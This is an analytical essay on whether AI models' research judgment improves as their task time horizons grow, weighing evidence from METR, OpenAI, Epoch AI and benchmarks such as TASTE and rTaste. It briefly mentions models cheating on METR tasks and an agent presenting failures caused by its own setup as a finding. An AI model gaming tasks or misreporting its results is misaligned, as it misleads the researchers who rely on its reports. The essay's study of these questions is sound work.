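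*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, also links the faster growth to reinforcement learning. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. By November 2026, METR's doubling time showed no sign of this slowdown.

In the April 2026 Redwood Research post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt reports a much larger difference between tasks. He finds that agents do best on software engineering tasks that need few new ideas and can be verified easily and with few resources. He estimated that public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on these tasks, about 20 times longer than on METR's suite. He had expected it to be four times longer.

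Greenblatt's explanation is that an agent can write a set of tests and then improve its program against them until its budget runs out. It makes poor decisions along the way, but the tests expose many of the resulting mistakes, which the agent can then fix. In his own trials, agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on large software projects, despite often setting bad priorities. On a hard AI research task, they made only a few days to a little over a week of progress. They were not very good at finding ideas, deciding which to pursue or dividing their time among them.

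These results help answer an objection to the separate-signal view, that a model with poor judgment could not complete months of work. When work is easy to check, an agent can try many things and keep what works. Such projects may also be easy to divide among a large team of programmers, who could each spend a few days fixing failing tests. The projects may therefore not need the sustained planning that METR's long tasks are supposed to require.

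But Greenblatt's explanation complicates the argument about training, because verifiability helps a model check its own work during a task as well as helping developers train it. He thinks most of the drop in performance occurs between tasks that agents can easily check themselves and tasks that only the developer can easily check. Performance seems to drop much less between those and tasks that nobody can easily check. If so, much of the advantage on checkable tasks comes from feedback while the agent works, and that part doesn't show that training failed to improve the agent's judgment.

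One researcher looked for such patterns in METR's own task data and found very little. GPT-5.4 graded the tasks on about 25 properties, mostly yes-or-no ones such as whether an agent could easily check its score, whether the task resembled common training tasks and whether it needed new ideas. The researcher then compared these grades with how far four models' success rates differed from what METR's curve predicted for tasks of that length. The three properties that had seemed most promising beforehand had small effects with wide margins of error, and one effect was the opposite of what was expected. Among the other properties, only one was statistically significant, which was whether known approaches were enough to solve the task. It was barely significant, and on just one of three statistical measures.

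The researcher still thinks that agents are unusually strong on certain kinds of task, and attributes the null result mostly to the data and the method. The grades might be unreliable, human times are imprecise, and models that cheated scored zero even on tasks they might have solved honestly. More fundamentally, a program can score every task in METR's suite, so the comparison includes no judgment-heavy work. The result is evidence against simple explanations of which checkable tasks agents find hard, but it is little evidence on whether judgment lags.

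### Could models learn judgment from the record of science?

Defenders of the one-skill view can reply that a model doesn't have to wait three months for each lesson. In pretraining, it reads about a vast number of projects that took people years. Papers, reviews and histories of science contain many judgments about which questions were worth asking, and evidence of what happened next. Ord thinks pretraining gives language models their breadth, while reinforcement learning mainly adds depth in narrow areas. For example, when DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train agents on Atari games, learning one game usually made it harder to learn another.

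The published record has gaps, though. Researchers publish fewer failures than successes, and their papers usually describe the approach that worked and omit the ones they rejected. The record is probably a better source on choosing problems than on deciding when to abandon them, because later work shows which topics mattered, but people seldom write about when and why they dropped a project. Outcome rewards are better for teaching when to abandon a project than which problem to choose, so pretraining and reinforcement learning may each supply some of what the other lacks. Judgment learned from old papers would still lose value as the field moved on.

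General reasoning may also transfer. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained copies of a small language model with the same algorithm and number of prompts. They trained one copy on math problems, using a program to check its answers, and another on open-ended conversation, using scores from a reward model, which is trained to predict human preferences.

| Model | Math test | Open-ended conversation |
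|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Trained on checked math | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Trained on scored conversation | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Math training improved conversation a great deal, although some of that gain may come from an untuned model learning to give orderly answers. More training on checkable questions added almost nothing. Another model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, reached only 30.3% on the conversation test. This fits the separate-signal view, which predicts that transfer is real but achieves much less than direct feedback. But the models were small and gave single answers instead of doing long agentic tasks, and good conversation is very different from good research judgment.

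*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* offers another reply, that a task can look uncheckable because current models are so bad at it. The paper tested 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, on reproducing a published AI safety experiment, and scored each attempt against 14 requirements. Before GPT-5, almost every attempt failed as a whole, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The earliest attempts were so poor that a checker could hardly have told better ones from worse ones. Research ideas could be improving unnoticed in the same way, getting closer to useful with each generation of models without yet being useful. This evidence is indirect, because the models were asked to reproduce an experiment that other people had chosen and designed.

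### What each side must assume about transfer

The one-skill view is right only if reinforcement learning on checkable tasks also improves judgment, or if pretraining drives the growth of both judgment and time horizons. If judgment came from pretraining while reinforcement learning lengthened horizons, a developer could spend more on reinforcement learning and get a model with a longer horizon but no better judgment, which the view rules out.

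The separate-signal view holds only if that transfer stays weak even as tasks grow to weeks and months, and if agents keep finding ways to complete longer tasks without much better judgment, as Greenblatt's agents do by testing and retrying. Experiments that train judgment directly could close the gap between time horizons and judgment without proving the view wrong, since they would supply the missing signal. The assumption of weak transfer is easier to defend for problem selection, which outcome rewards barely affect. For abandonment decisions, the view requires that an agent can learn when to switch approaches on a solvable task without learning when to give up on a project that may have no solution.

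Transfer could also be partial, so that judgment improves more slowly than time horizons grow. Greenblatt thinks taste is improving substantially more slowly than general agentic ability. He suggests that taste comes mostly from pretraining or from reinforcement learning in the same field, and that pretraining may be progressing two to three times more slowly than AI overall. If so, judgment in fields without much reinforcement learning would take two to three years to improve as much as AI overall does in one. He also thought pretraining might speed up in 2026, in which case judgment could improve quickly without any new training signal.

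## Have models improved at judgment-heavy work as their time horizons grew?

Greenblatt's figures were one researcher's estimates. In November 2026, three organizations published more direct evidence. METR reported on judgment-heavy tasks, OpenAI on the work its researchers give to agents, and Epoch AI on jobs its staff do regularly. In all three, models did worse than you would expect from their time horizons or benchmark scores. But not all of this work depends on judgment, and newer models mostly did better than older ones.

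### METR's judgment-heavy tasks

Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization tasks. METR also gave models tasks that no program can grade, related to automating AI research. These included designing a new evaluation (a test of what AI models can do) and scoring philosophical arguments.

Designing an evaluation is fairly close to problem selection. METR already has hundreds of tasks, so a useful proposal has to measure something those tasks don't, and the result has to matter to someone. The designer also has to foresee practical problems, such as a shortcut that lets a model score well without the ability being tested. METR's researchers scored the proposals and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

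Another finding in the same summary seems to contradict this. METR rates newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at evaluation design, while the models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The two findings are consistent if the rating describes the quality of the work and usefulness depends on whether METR wants the result. A competent proposal could still measure something METR already measures, or something nobody needs to know. On that reading, models learned to design a sound evaluation before they learned to choose one worth building, which is the order the separate-signal view predicts. Alternatively, the best proposals may have only just met the standard, and METR's staff may have had no use for work of that quality.

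A count of zero is also weaker evidence than it looks. If METR's staff had read 20 proposals and found none useful, the true share of useful proposals could still be as high as 14%, because at that rate 20 in a row would fail about 5% of the time. Experienced people also have many ideas for evaluations that nobody builds. The zero indicates that models are still well short of what METR needs, but they could have improved a good deal without changing the count. The ratings are better evidence of that improvement.

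Models also fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Nobody can check these scores against facts, so the natural standard is agreement with careful human raters. METR had already used similar material, a dataset called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, as one of the five tasks on which it tested Opus 5.5 before release (METR, 2026). Researchers need to judge arguments when an idea is too new to test, but scoring an argument doesn't involve choosing a question or giving one up. Benchmarks in which models choose between research proposals come closer to testing research judgment.

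METR's June evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 shows the gap within a single model. On 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations (METR, 2026). On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. Choosing the wrong measure can ruin a project even if every later step goes well. However, this was one research task, and the model also sometimes misread nuanced instructions on the software tasks, so its trouble was not limited to open-ended work.

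METR tested the next version, Mythos 5.1, on Sunlight, a task in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report about it (METR, 2026). It then judged Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". It based this mainly on information from Anthropic and on a constrained version of NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model quickly (METR, 2026). The Speedrun task is almost exactly the job of the agent with the training script. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain.

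METR reports that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. But Matt Putz, a contributor to the November update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. An expert has to review each proposed evaluation, whereas a program can grade thousands of runs overnight. The experts' standards could also easily rise after a year of reading competent proposals, and their ratings would then understate progress.

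### The tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's evidence comes from ordinary work. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labor. In its November post, OpenAI reports that agents completed without intervention 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. A lack of judgment alone would not explain why agents did worse on the coding tasks, because programs can test most inference code by measuring its speed and comparing its output with that of the old version. Agents may have struggled because a change in one part of the code can affect many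 others.

OpenAI warns that researchers changed what they delegated over the period. The rise from 23% to 46% would understate the improvement if researchers came to trust agents with harder two-hour tasks, and overstate it if they learned which two-hour tasks agents do well and kept the rest for themselves. OpenAI reported in its September post that delegation of higher-level and longer tasks was becoming more common, which is some reason to favor the first possibility.

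For the September post, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify whether delegated tasks had succeeded and to estimate how long they would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The intervention rate combines cases where a person supplied a fact the agent had no way to know, such as where a colleague had moved a file, with cases where a person supplied a decision the agent should have made, such as to stop adjusting one setting and try a different method. Only the second kind is evidence of poor judgment.

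OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of the phases of AI research. The first phase, high-level planning, covers deciding what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. Agent use grew in every category from January to August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the tokens, as one would expect if people were still making these decisions themselves. However, token counts are a poor measure of judgment, because a decision to drop a project fits in one sentence, while the project's code may fill thousands of lines.

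These figures measure how well agents do tasks that someone else has chosen. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain in September, which probably removed many of the judgment-heavy ones. The success rates are therefore better evidence about real work in general than about research judgment.

### Company data and extrapolated horizons

In Naam's analysis, OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work was only about 12 minutes. Similar figures that Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model imply about 9 minutes. Naam's benchmark-derived estimates, converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, were a little over six hours for both companies' models, or 33 times OpenAI's real-work horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best models on September 1, the same method gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80%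 horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

Naam lists three objections to this comparison. The index may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and some tasks people give to agents may be impossible.

A large gap remains without the index, so the objection about it matters less. METR measured 50% horizons of up to 27 hours directly, and Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter. That suggests an 80% horizon of 4.5 to 6.75 hours on METR's tasks, or roughly 22 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. This is only a rough check, because the best public model may not be one of OpenAI's.

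If Anthropic is far ahead, that could help explain the ratio of 133, which compares OpenAI's results with the best models from any company. It can't explain the ratio of 33, which compares OpenAI's models with estimates for those same models. Naam used little data from Anthropic because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. METR did look inside Anthropic and wrote *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

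Impossible requests could make a much larger difference, because they lower the success rate on tasks of every length.

### How much of the gap is judgment?

Suppose that a share u of the delegated tasks is impossible, and that the agent completes a possible task of length t with probability p(t). Its overall success rate is then

(1 − u) × p(t)

If one task in eight is impossible, an agent needs to complete about 91% of the possible ones (0.8 / 0.875) to reach 80% overall. If one in five is impossible, it needs to complete every possible one, so even an excellent agent would have an 80% horizon close to zero.

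OpenAI's own figures show how much impossible tasks could affect the 80% horizon. Agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours, which can be treated as a 46% success rate at about 2.8 hours. If every task is possible, a slope of β = 0.6, which is typical of METR's results, gives an 80% horizon of about 28 minutes. If one in eight is impossible, the horizon falls to about 12 minutes, which matches Naam's figure. In that case, the horizon on the possible tasks alone would be about 39 minutes, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to about tenfold.

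One in eight is the share that makes these numbers fit, not an estimate. The calculation also assumes that the 46% and the 12 minutes describe similar models and tasks. But anything that makes short tasks fail as often as long ones has the same effect, including missing permissions and requests too vague to act on. An 80% horizon is very sensitive to such problems.

The ratio of 33 also exaggerates the difference in ability. Fithian found that METR's tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly harder for models than those that take 2 minutes. If the same is true of OpenAI's tasks, an agent with a 12-minute horizon is nearly as capable as one with a 30-minute horizon, and a 30-minute horizon would have made the ratio only 13.

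Missing context could explain much of the remaining tenfold gap, and possibly all of it. METR's human times come mostly from people who were new to the task, as an agent usually is, whereas a researcher at OpenAI may have worked with the same code for years. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix problems in METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. At that ratio, a task that takes an OpenAI researcher two hours might take a skilled newcomer 10 to 36 hours. However, OpenAI's times are estimates, and it is not clear how much familiarity with the code they assume.

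Messy code probably also contributes, since agents did badly on complex inference code and the models METR tested do worse on messier tasks of the same length. Impossible requests, missing context and messy code could together explain Naam's gap even if the agents' research judgment were as good as the researchers'. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for the separate-signal view, but much stronger evidence that a company cannot treat METR's time horizon as the length of the real tasks it can safely give an agent.

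The categories also overlap. A good researcher notices when a request is impossible, or asks for missing information before spending four hours on a guess. An agent that stops after ten minutes and reports that the necessary data do not exist was right to stop. If OpenAI's classifier counts this as a failure, some of the failures on impossible tasks are examples of good judgment.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

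Epoch AI tested more directly whether models could do its employees' jobs. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a set of tasks that its staff do regularly, including planning research projects and designing graphics. The models have to gather context and use tools, as the staff do. Epoch AI grades each result against a rubric of the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. The score is the percentage of requirements met, and 100% means Epoch AI would be willing to automate the task.

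In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best average scores among six models, at 65%. Epoch AI would still have rejected or sent back every task if a person had handed it in, so the score does not mean that the models could take over 65% of the work. They may also have met mostly the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

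Poor judgment can spoil research even when the code works. In one pilot experiment (a small trial before the main study), GPT-6 Astra tested other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own setup had caused them. A laboratory that trusted this result might abandon a promising project or spend months trying to explain an effect that didn't exist.

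Models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. But open-ended work includes much more than research judgment. For example, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style and still produced a chart with too much information. That may reflect poor visual taste, which has little to do with choosing a research problem.

Epoch AI repeated the test with newer models in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and miss the key findings.

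The 17-point difference between the two leading models is some evidence against the one-skill view, because the models roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark performance. If judgment came with general ability, they should have scored about the same. However, the index doesn't measure time horizons, and the scores cover graphic design as well as research. The difference might also just reflect Fable 5.2 following detailed instructions more closely. A similar difference on the research tasks alone, between models with equal time horizons, would be stronger evidence against the view.

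The models also preferred their own output to better human work. An agent that can't recognize better work will gain much less from generating many proposals, and may stop looking once it has an answer of its own.

### Level and slope

All this evidence puts models below the standard of skilled people on judgment-heavy work, at least for now. That is a finding about their level. The dispute between the two views depends more on the slope, meaning how fast models improve. If judgment improved at the same rate as everything else but started further back, models would still be behind today, and the one-skill view could still be right. The results that allow a comparison over time mostly show improvement:

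| Work | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Designing evaluations for METR | "Clearly below the bar" | "Borderline above the bar" about a year later |
| Delegated tasks of two to four hours at OpenAI | 23% in March | 46% in November |
| Epoch AI's tasks, leading Anthropic model | 65% in October | 82% in November |
| Epoch AI's tasks, leading OpenAI model | 65% in October | 65% in November |

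OpenAI's results suggest that time horizons grew at a rate close to METR's. On a curve with β = 0.6, a rise from 23% to 46% corresponds to about 1.75 doublings of the time horizon. Over eight months, that is one doubling every 4.6 months, compared with 3.6 months on METR's tasks. With a flatter curve, which would fit Naam's very short 80% horizons better, the doubling time would be about three months. Both figures are hard to reconcile with Naam's finding of slow growth from June to October. Progress may have been faster in the spring, or agents may have improved less on short tasks than on longer ones.

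Epoch AI's scores bear more directly on judgment, but they cover only two rounds, a month apart. The share of requirements that Anthropic's model missed fell from 35% to 18%. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, which METR had found much stronger on verifiable tasks, so in this case both kinds of work improved together. OpenAI's average did not change between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. If the one-skill view is right, GPT-6.2 Astra should also have gained little on long checkable tasks. Neither company's result shows why its scores did or didn't improve, because developers can train on open-ended work separately.

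METR's ratings cover the longest period and come closest to measuring problem selection, but they have no unit. At the November doubling time, the time horizon grows about tenfold in a year, and nobody can say whether moving from clearly below a bar to just above it is more or less progress than that. There is even less evidence on decisions to abandon an approach. The most direct is Epoch AI's remark that models rely on their first attempts, which describes only the latest models.

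## Can models tell which research is worth doing?

In most of the work that METR, OpenAI and Epoch AI examined, somebody had already chosen the problem. Other researchers have asked models which of several projects or experiments is most worth doing. Nobody knows the true value of a project that hasn't been carried out, so these researchers have judged models' choices by comparing them with experts' preferences, other models' judgments, and what people later did or cited.

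### Choosing between safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. The team began with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 inferred a question that might have motivated each proposal, and after some editing the team had 45 questions. One was what research would help when a model's defenses score well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks after release. Opus 4.6 then drafted about 80 new proposals for each question, and several rounds of filtering left three per question, or 135 in all.

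Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, judged these proposals. Four of them scored each set of three from 1 to 5 and reported their confidence. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Because the pairs talked separately, Baig and colleagues could compare each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair.

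Before the discussions, researchers agreed with these outsiders 53% of the time, where chance would give 50%. After the discussions, overall agreement was 49%. Agreement rose only among judgments that researchers made with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%. The 68% figure rests on 65 comparisons, so some of the rise may be luck.

Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases they made different predictions, for instance about whether a technique would work in new settings. In 21% they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently, and in 17% one of them had misread the proposal.

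For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence after discussion. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, since one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166. This left 92 pairs. Other researchers agree with the preferred answers an estimated 77% of the time. This estimate is probably slightly too low because it often combines scores from two people who each read only one of the proposals. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

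Nineteen models, released between October 2025 and August 2026, scored between about 41% and 60% at their highest reasoning effort. Only Anthropic's Fable 5, at 60%, did better than chance, and only narrowly. Even that could be luck, because the best of 19 models guessing at random would be expected to score about 60% on 92 pairs. Fable 5's improvement with more reasoning effort is better evidence of skill. Its score rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version where it scored one proposal at a time. No other model improved with effort in both versions.

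Fable 5 seems to have consistently applied a different standard from the researchers'. Both the researchers and the models had instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the motivating question, but the models often judged by the question anyway. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs that combined proposals for different questions. Since it scored 60% overall, it must have agreed with the researchers on only about 4 of the 18 pairs written for the same question, when guessing would give 9. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

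Part of the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is therefore a failure to follow instructions. On pairs for different questions, where this matters less, researchers agreed with one another about 79% of the time, so the gap was only around ten points. Preferring the proposal that answers the question isn't always bad judgment, because a manager who asks for help with a particular problem usually wants a proposal about that problem.

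### Did anyone have enough time to judge?

The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, or about ten minutes each. The models worked from the written proposals and typically wrote no more than a few thousand tokens per judgment. Someone deciding whether to spend four months on a project would normally read related papers, talk to people who had tried something similar, and perhaps run a quick test.

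TASTE therefore measures first impressions. These matter in research, since people reject most ideas quickly, but they may be a poor guide to how well the model or the researchers would choose with a week to investigate. Fable 5 improved with more effort, which suggests that it could have done better. The researchers probably could have too, since many of their disagreements came from misreading a proposal or not knowing about earlier work.

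The comparison is also uneven because the preferred answers came from people who had talked to a colleague, while each model judged alone. Researchers working alone barely agreed with one another on the full set of proposals. The result is evidence that one model matches researchers' considered, confident judgments less well than other researchers do after their own discussion, but it doesn't show that a researcher reading alone would beat Fable 5.

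Opus 4.6's filtering of its drafts may also have lowered the models' scores. It removed most of the proposals it judged poor before anyone scored them. The remaining differences were largely ones it had missed, and similar models might miss them too. TASTE therefore gives a model little credit for telling a good proposal from a terrible one, although that ability would be useful to a researcher with a long list of rough ideas.

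### Choosing among one's own experiments

A research agent also has to think of the options it chooses between. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and asked for five small experiments on each that could show whether a direction deserves more work. Each model worked once alone and once as a team of copies. Before any experiment ran, the agent ranked its five experiments and forecast whether each would reach a threshold the agent had set.

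A separate agent then attempted all 415 experiments, with at most 45 minutes on one GPU for each, so each ranking agent's first choice could be compared with the options it had ranked lower. Three models assessed the results, and the experiment they valued most was the standard for judging the agent's first choice. No people took part, so there is no human score for comparison.

The agents had plenty of worthwhile ideas but showed much less skill at choosing among them. The assessors considered 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new, although only 73 of those went beyond the original paper in a way most researchers would not have thought of. The agents' top choice was the most valued experiment 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But always taking the experiment the agent had written first worked about as well. The agent's choice was only 3 percentage points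 better, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 points worse to 15 points better.

In 47% of cases, the agents' first choice was the experiment they had written down first. They also tended to write down obvious ideas first. On one paper, all eight agents built on the four larger models began with the same experiment, a check of a mathematical argument in the paper's appendix. A laboratory running hundreds of such agents might pay to test the same idea many times.

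The agents' own reading and searching also gave them no measurable advantage in predicting the results of their experiments. Kanke scored the forecasts by the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the experiment reached its threshold and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. The agents scored 0.192, which beat the 0.240 from always predicting the average success rate. But a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five descriptions, did about as well as the agents.

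However, all five experiments would run regardless of the ranking, and the agents had that information. An agent that could run only one might choose more carefully.

### Comparing models' choices with what researchers did

Published papers record which directions researchers took. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) let agents read the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and write proposals. They then compared more than 90,000 proposals with papers from the same areas published between January and August 2026. The six models were mostly small or inexpensive, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. As a human baseline, they measured how closely the 2026 papers resembled one another. The proposals resembled those papers 26% as closely in the literature they cited and 18% as closely in their ideas.

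Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is turning a recognized problem into a workable approach, rather than finding the problem. This would count against the separate-signal view, under which problem selection should be the weaker ability, but the evidence for their conclusion is mixed. The models' proposals shared problems with the 2026 papers much more often than they shared approaches, but the same was true among the papers themselves, because a problem is a broader category than a method. Meta's Llama 4 Scout reached about a third of the human level on both problems and approaches. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did worse on approaches than on problems, but even on problems it reached only 4% to 18% of the human level.

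Agents also chose a narrow range of problems when they weren't given a topic. In the study of automated research, the human papers covered 200 kinds of task, while an equal number of proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash covered 36. The proposals covered 125 kinds when each agent received a topic, and 192 when agents could also read earlier proposals. The model could write about a wide range of problems but didn't choose them unprompted.

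Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, gave eight models a smaller choice. Each model saw the goal and results of a machine learning paper and chose between two possible next steps. The paper's authors had recommended one, and the other came from a similar paper. Each of the 80 pairs appeared in both orders, and a model received credit only if it chose the authors' direction both times. Scores ranged from 45.0% for Llama 4 Maverick to 67.5% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 25% for guessing.

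Ten people also tried 23 of the pairs and chose the authors' direction 61% of the time. They saw each pair in only one order, so for them guessing would give 50%. The models' results can be put on the same scale. A model that changes its answer with the order chooses the authors' direction in exactly one of the two, so half of these pairs count in its favor:

- Gemini 3 Pro: 67.5% + ½ × 17.5% ≈ 76%
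- Llama 4 Maverick: 45.0% + ½ × 20.0% = 55%

Scored this way, six of the eight models did better than the people. Models look much better here than in TASTE, but most of the participants had only a bachelor's degree, and the 23 pairs may have been harder than the rest. A simple rule that involves no judgment about research would also have beaten every model. Choosing the option whose language is closer to the paper's gives the authors' direction 80% of the time.

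An early attempt, *TastyBench* (Mahajan, Yilin and yix, 2025), used citations instead. It gave models summaries of published papers in pairs and tested whether they could predict which paper would gain citations faster. The leading models of the time were bad at this, and the team suspected that citation rates were a poor measure.

### Good judgment or conformity?

All these standards reward agreement with somebody. A model with better judgment than the researchers would sometimes lose points for correctly disagreeing with them. We can estimate how much of a low score this could explain.

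Suppose a researcher picks the better of two proposals with probability q, and a model does so with probability m. If their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = qm + (1 − q)(1 − m)

Two equally good researchers who agree 77% of the time would each be right about 87% of the time, so a perfect model would agree with them on about 87% of pairs. Fable 5 agreed with them on 60%, which would make it right about 64% of the time. A model that scored 50% would be guessing. On these assumptions, better judgment than the researchers' cannot explain the models' low scores on TASTE.

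However, the assumption of independent mistakes is doubtful. The ten researchers came from one fellowship program and one research center, and probably shared opinions about which topics were important. In the extreme case, their agreement would reflect only the fashions of their field, q would be 50%, and even a perfect model would score 50%. TASTE can't distinguish these cases, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which were worthwhile.

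A model could also raise its score by learning the researchers' preferences. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of earlier preferences, the models often relied on crude rules, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked. These rules might help a model agree with the researchers without making it any better at choosing research.

Citations have a similar weakness. Trehan and Chopra point to earlier work showing that citations reflect the visibility of authors and laboratories more than the quality of the research. This also matters to anyone who trains models on citations. They are equally cautious about their own standard, calling a match "author alignment" instead of accuracy because the direction from the other paper could be better.

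Scoring proposals by comparing them with later papers penalizes good ideas that researchers have not yet had. To see whether this explained the low scores, Zhong and colleagues asked 11 reviewers to rate 96 proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. Reviewers rated the papers' likelihood of success at 71 out of 100 on average, compared with 50 for the proposals. The gap was 15 points for proposals that resembled a paper and 26 for those that didn't. Zhong and colleagues take this as evidence that the unusual proposals were weaker rather than overlooked opportunities.

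That is reasonable evidence, but it has two problems. Reviewers correctly suspected that AI had written 86% of the proposals, so they may have marked them down for it. The papers also had an advantage, since their authors had already done the work and ideas that failed early rarely become papers.

The same data also show that choosing a model by how often its ideas match later papers can mean choosing the one with much worse proposals. Llama 4 Scout's ideas matched later papers most often, but reviewers gave its proposals the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer papers, but its proposals were rated 46.9, close to the papers' own 49.5.

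Running the experiments, as Kanke did, removes some of the guesswork. But models still had to judge which results were valuable, and they ranked obvious experiments higher. Two of the three judges were also among the models being tested. An agent's ranking agreed more with judges from its own company than with those from other companies, which suggests that models from the same company have similar preferences about research.

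### Do scores rise with general ability?

If the one-skill view is right, models with longer time horizons should also choose research better. Most of these studies were not designed to test this, but they contain some relevant comparisons:

| Test | Models compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with safety researchers (Baig and colleagues) | 19 models in order of release | No clear rise |
| Proposing sound, valuable and new experiments (Kanke) | Four larger models and two smaller ones | About three in five and one in five |
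| Choosing the authors' next step in both orders (Trehan and Chopra) | A larger and a smaller model from each of three companies | Larger model ahead by 5 to 7.5 points |
| Matching the ideas in later papers (Zhong and colleagues) | Two older models and four newer ones | 26% and 14% of the human level |

Results on TASTE seem to count against the view that research judgment is part of being able to do long tasks. METR's estimate of the time horizon rose from under 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but both models scored near chance on TASTE. So did every later model tested except Fable 5. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general agentic benchmarks but did no better than guessing on TASTE. However, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, which is large enough to hide a modest improvement.

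The results from rTaste are more favorable. The smaller GPT-6 Luna proposed sound experiments as often as GPT-6.1 Sol, but its sound experiments gave informative evidence only 38% of the time, compared with 74% for Sol's. The larger model was better at designing experiments that would answer the question, which is part of research judgment. Kanke does not show that larger models were also better at ranking their experiments, so the evidence that ability helps is stronger for designing experiments than for choosing among them.

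Similar general ability did not produce similar choices, though. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had tied in October when Epoch AI tested models on its own work. In rTaste, experiments by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way more often than those by Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, by 48 percentage points. This difference may reflect style rather than judgment that varies independently of ability, because the models that assessed the results recommended a larger study more often for the two Claude models' experiments.

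The other comparisons are less informative. In the study of next steps, the larger models' advantage is within the margin of error, and part of it comes only from greater consistency. When scored the same way as the human participants, Claude Opus 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 tie at 64%. The older models' lead in matching later papers comes largely from Llama 4 Scout, whose proposals reviewers rated worst.

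Ability has a much clearer effect when someone else chooses the problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions from each result before planning the next experiment. The same coding agent ran the experiments for every model, to separate experimental judgment from programming skill. Opus 5.5 did best, reaching the score of the best human attempt with about 43% of the computing time (95% confidence interval: 23% to 87%).

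This kind of efficiency has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, close to the 3.6 months that METR found for time horizons. The models' final scores, however, took 14.6 months to double and showed no acceleration. TasteVal is still good evidence that choosing experiments within a project, where the model sees a result after each choice, is part of the same skill as doing long tasks, but it cannot show whether models can tell which projects are worth starting.

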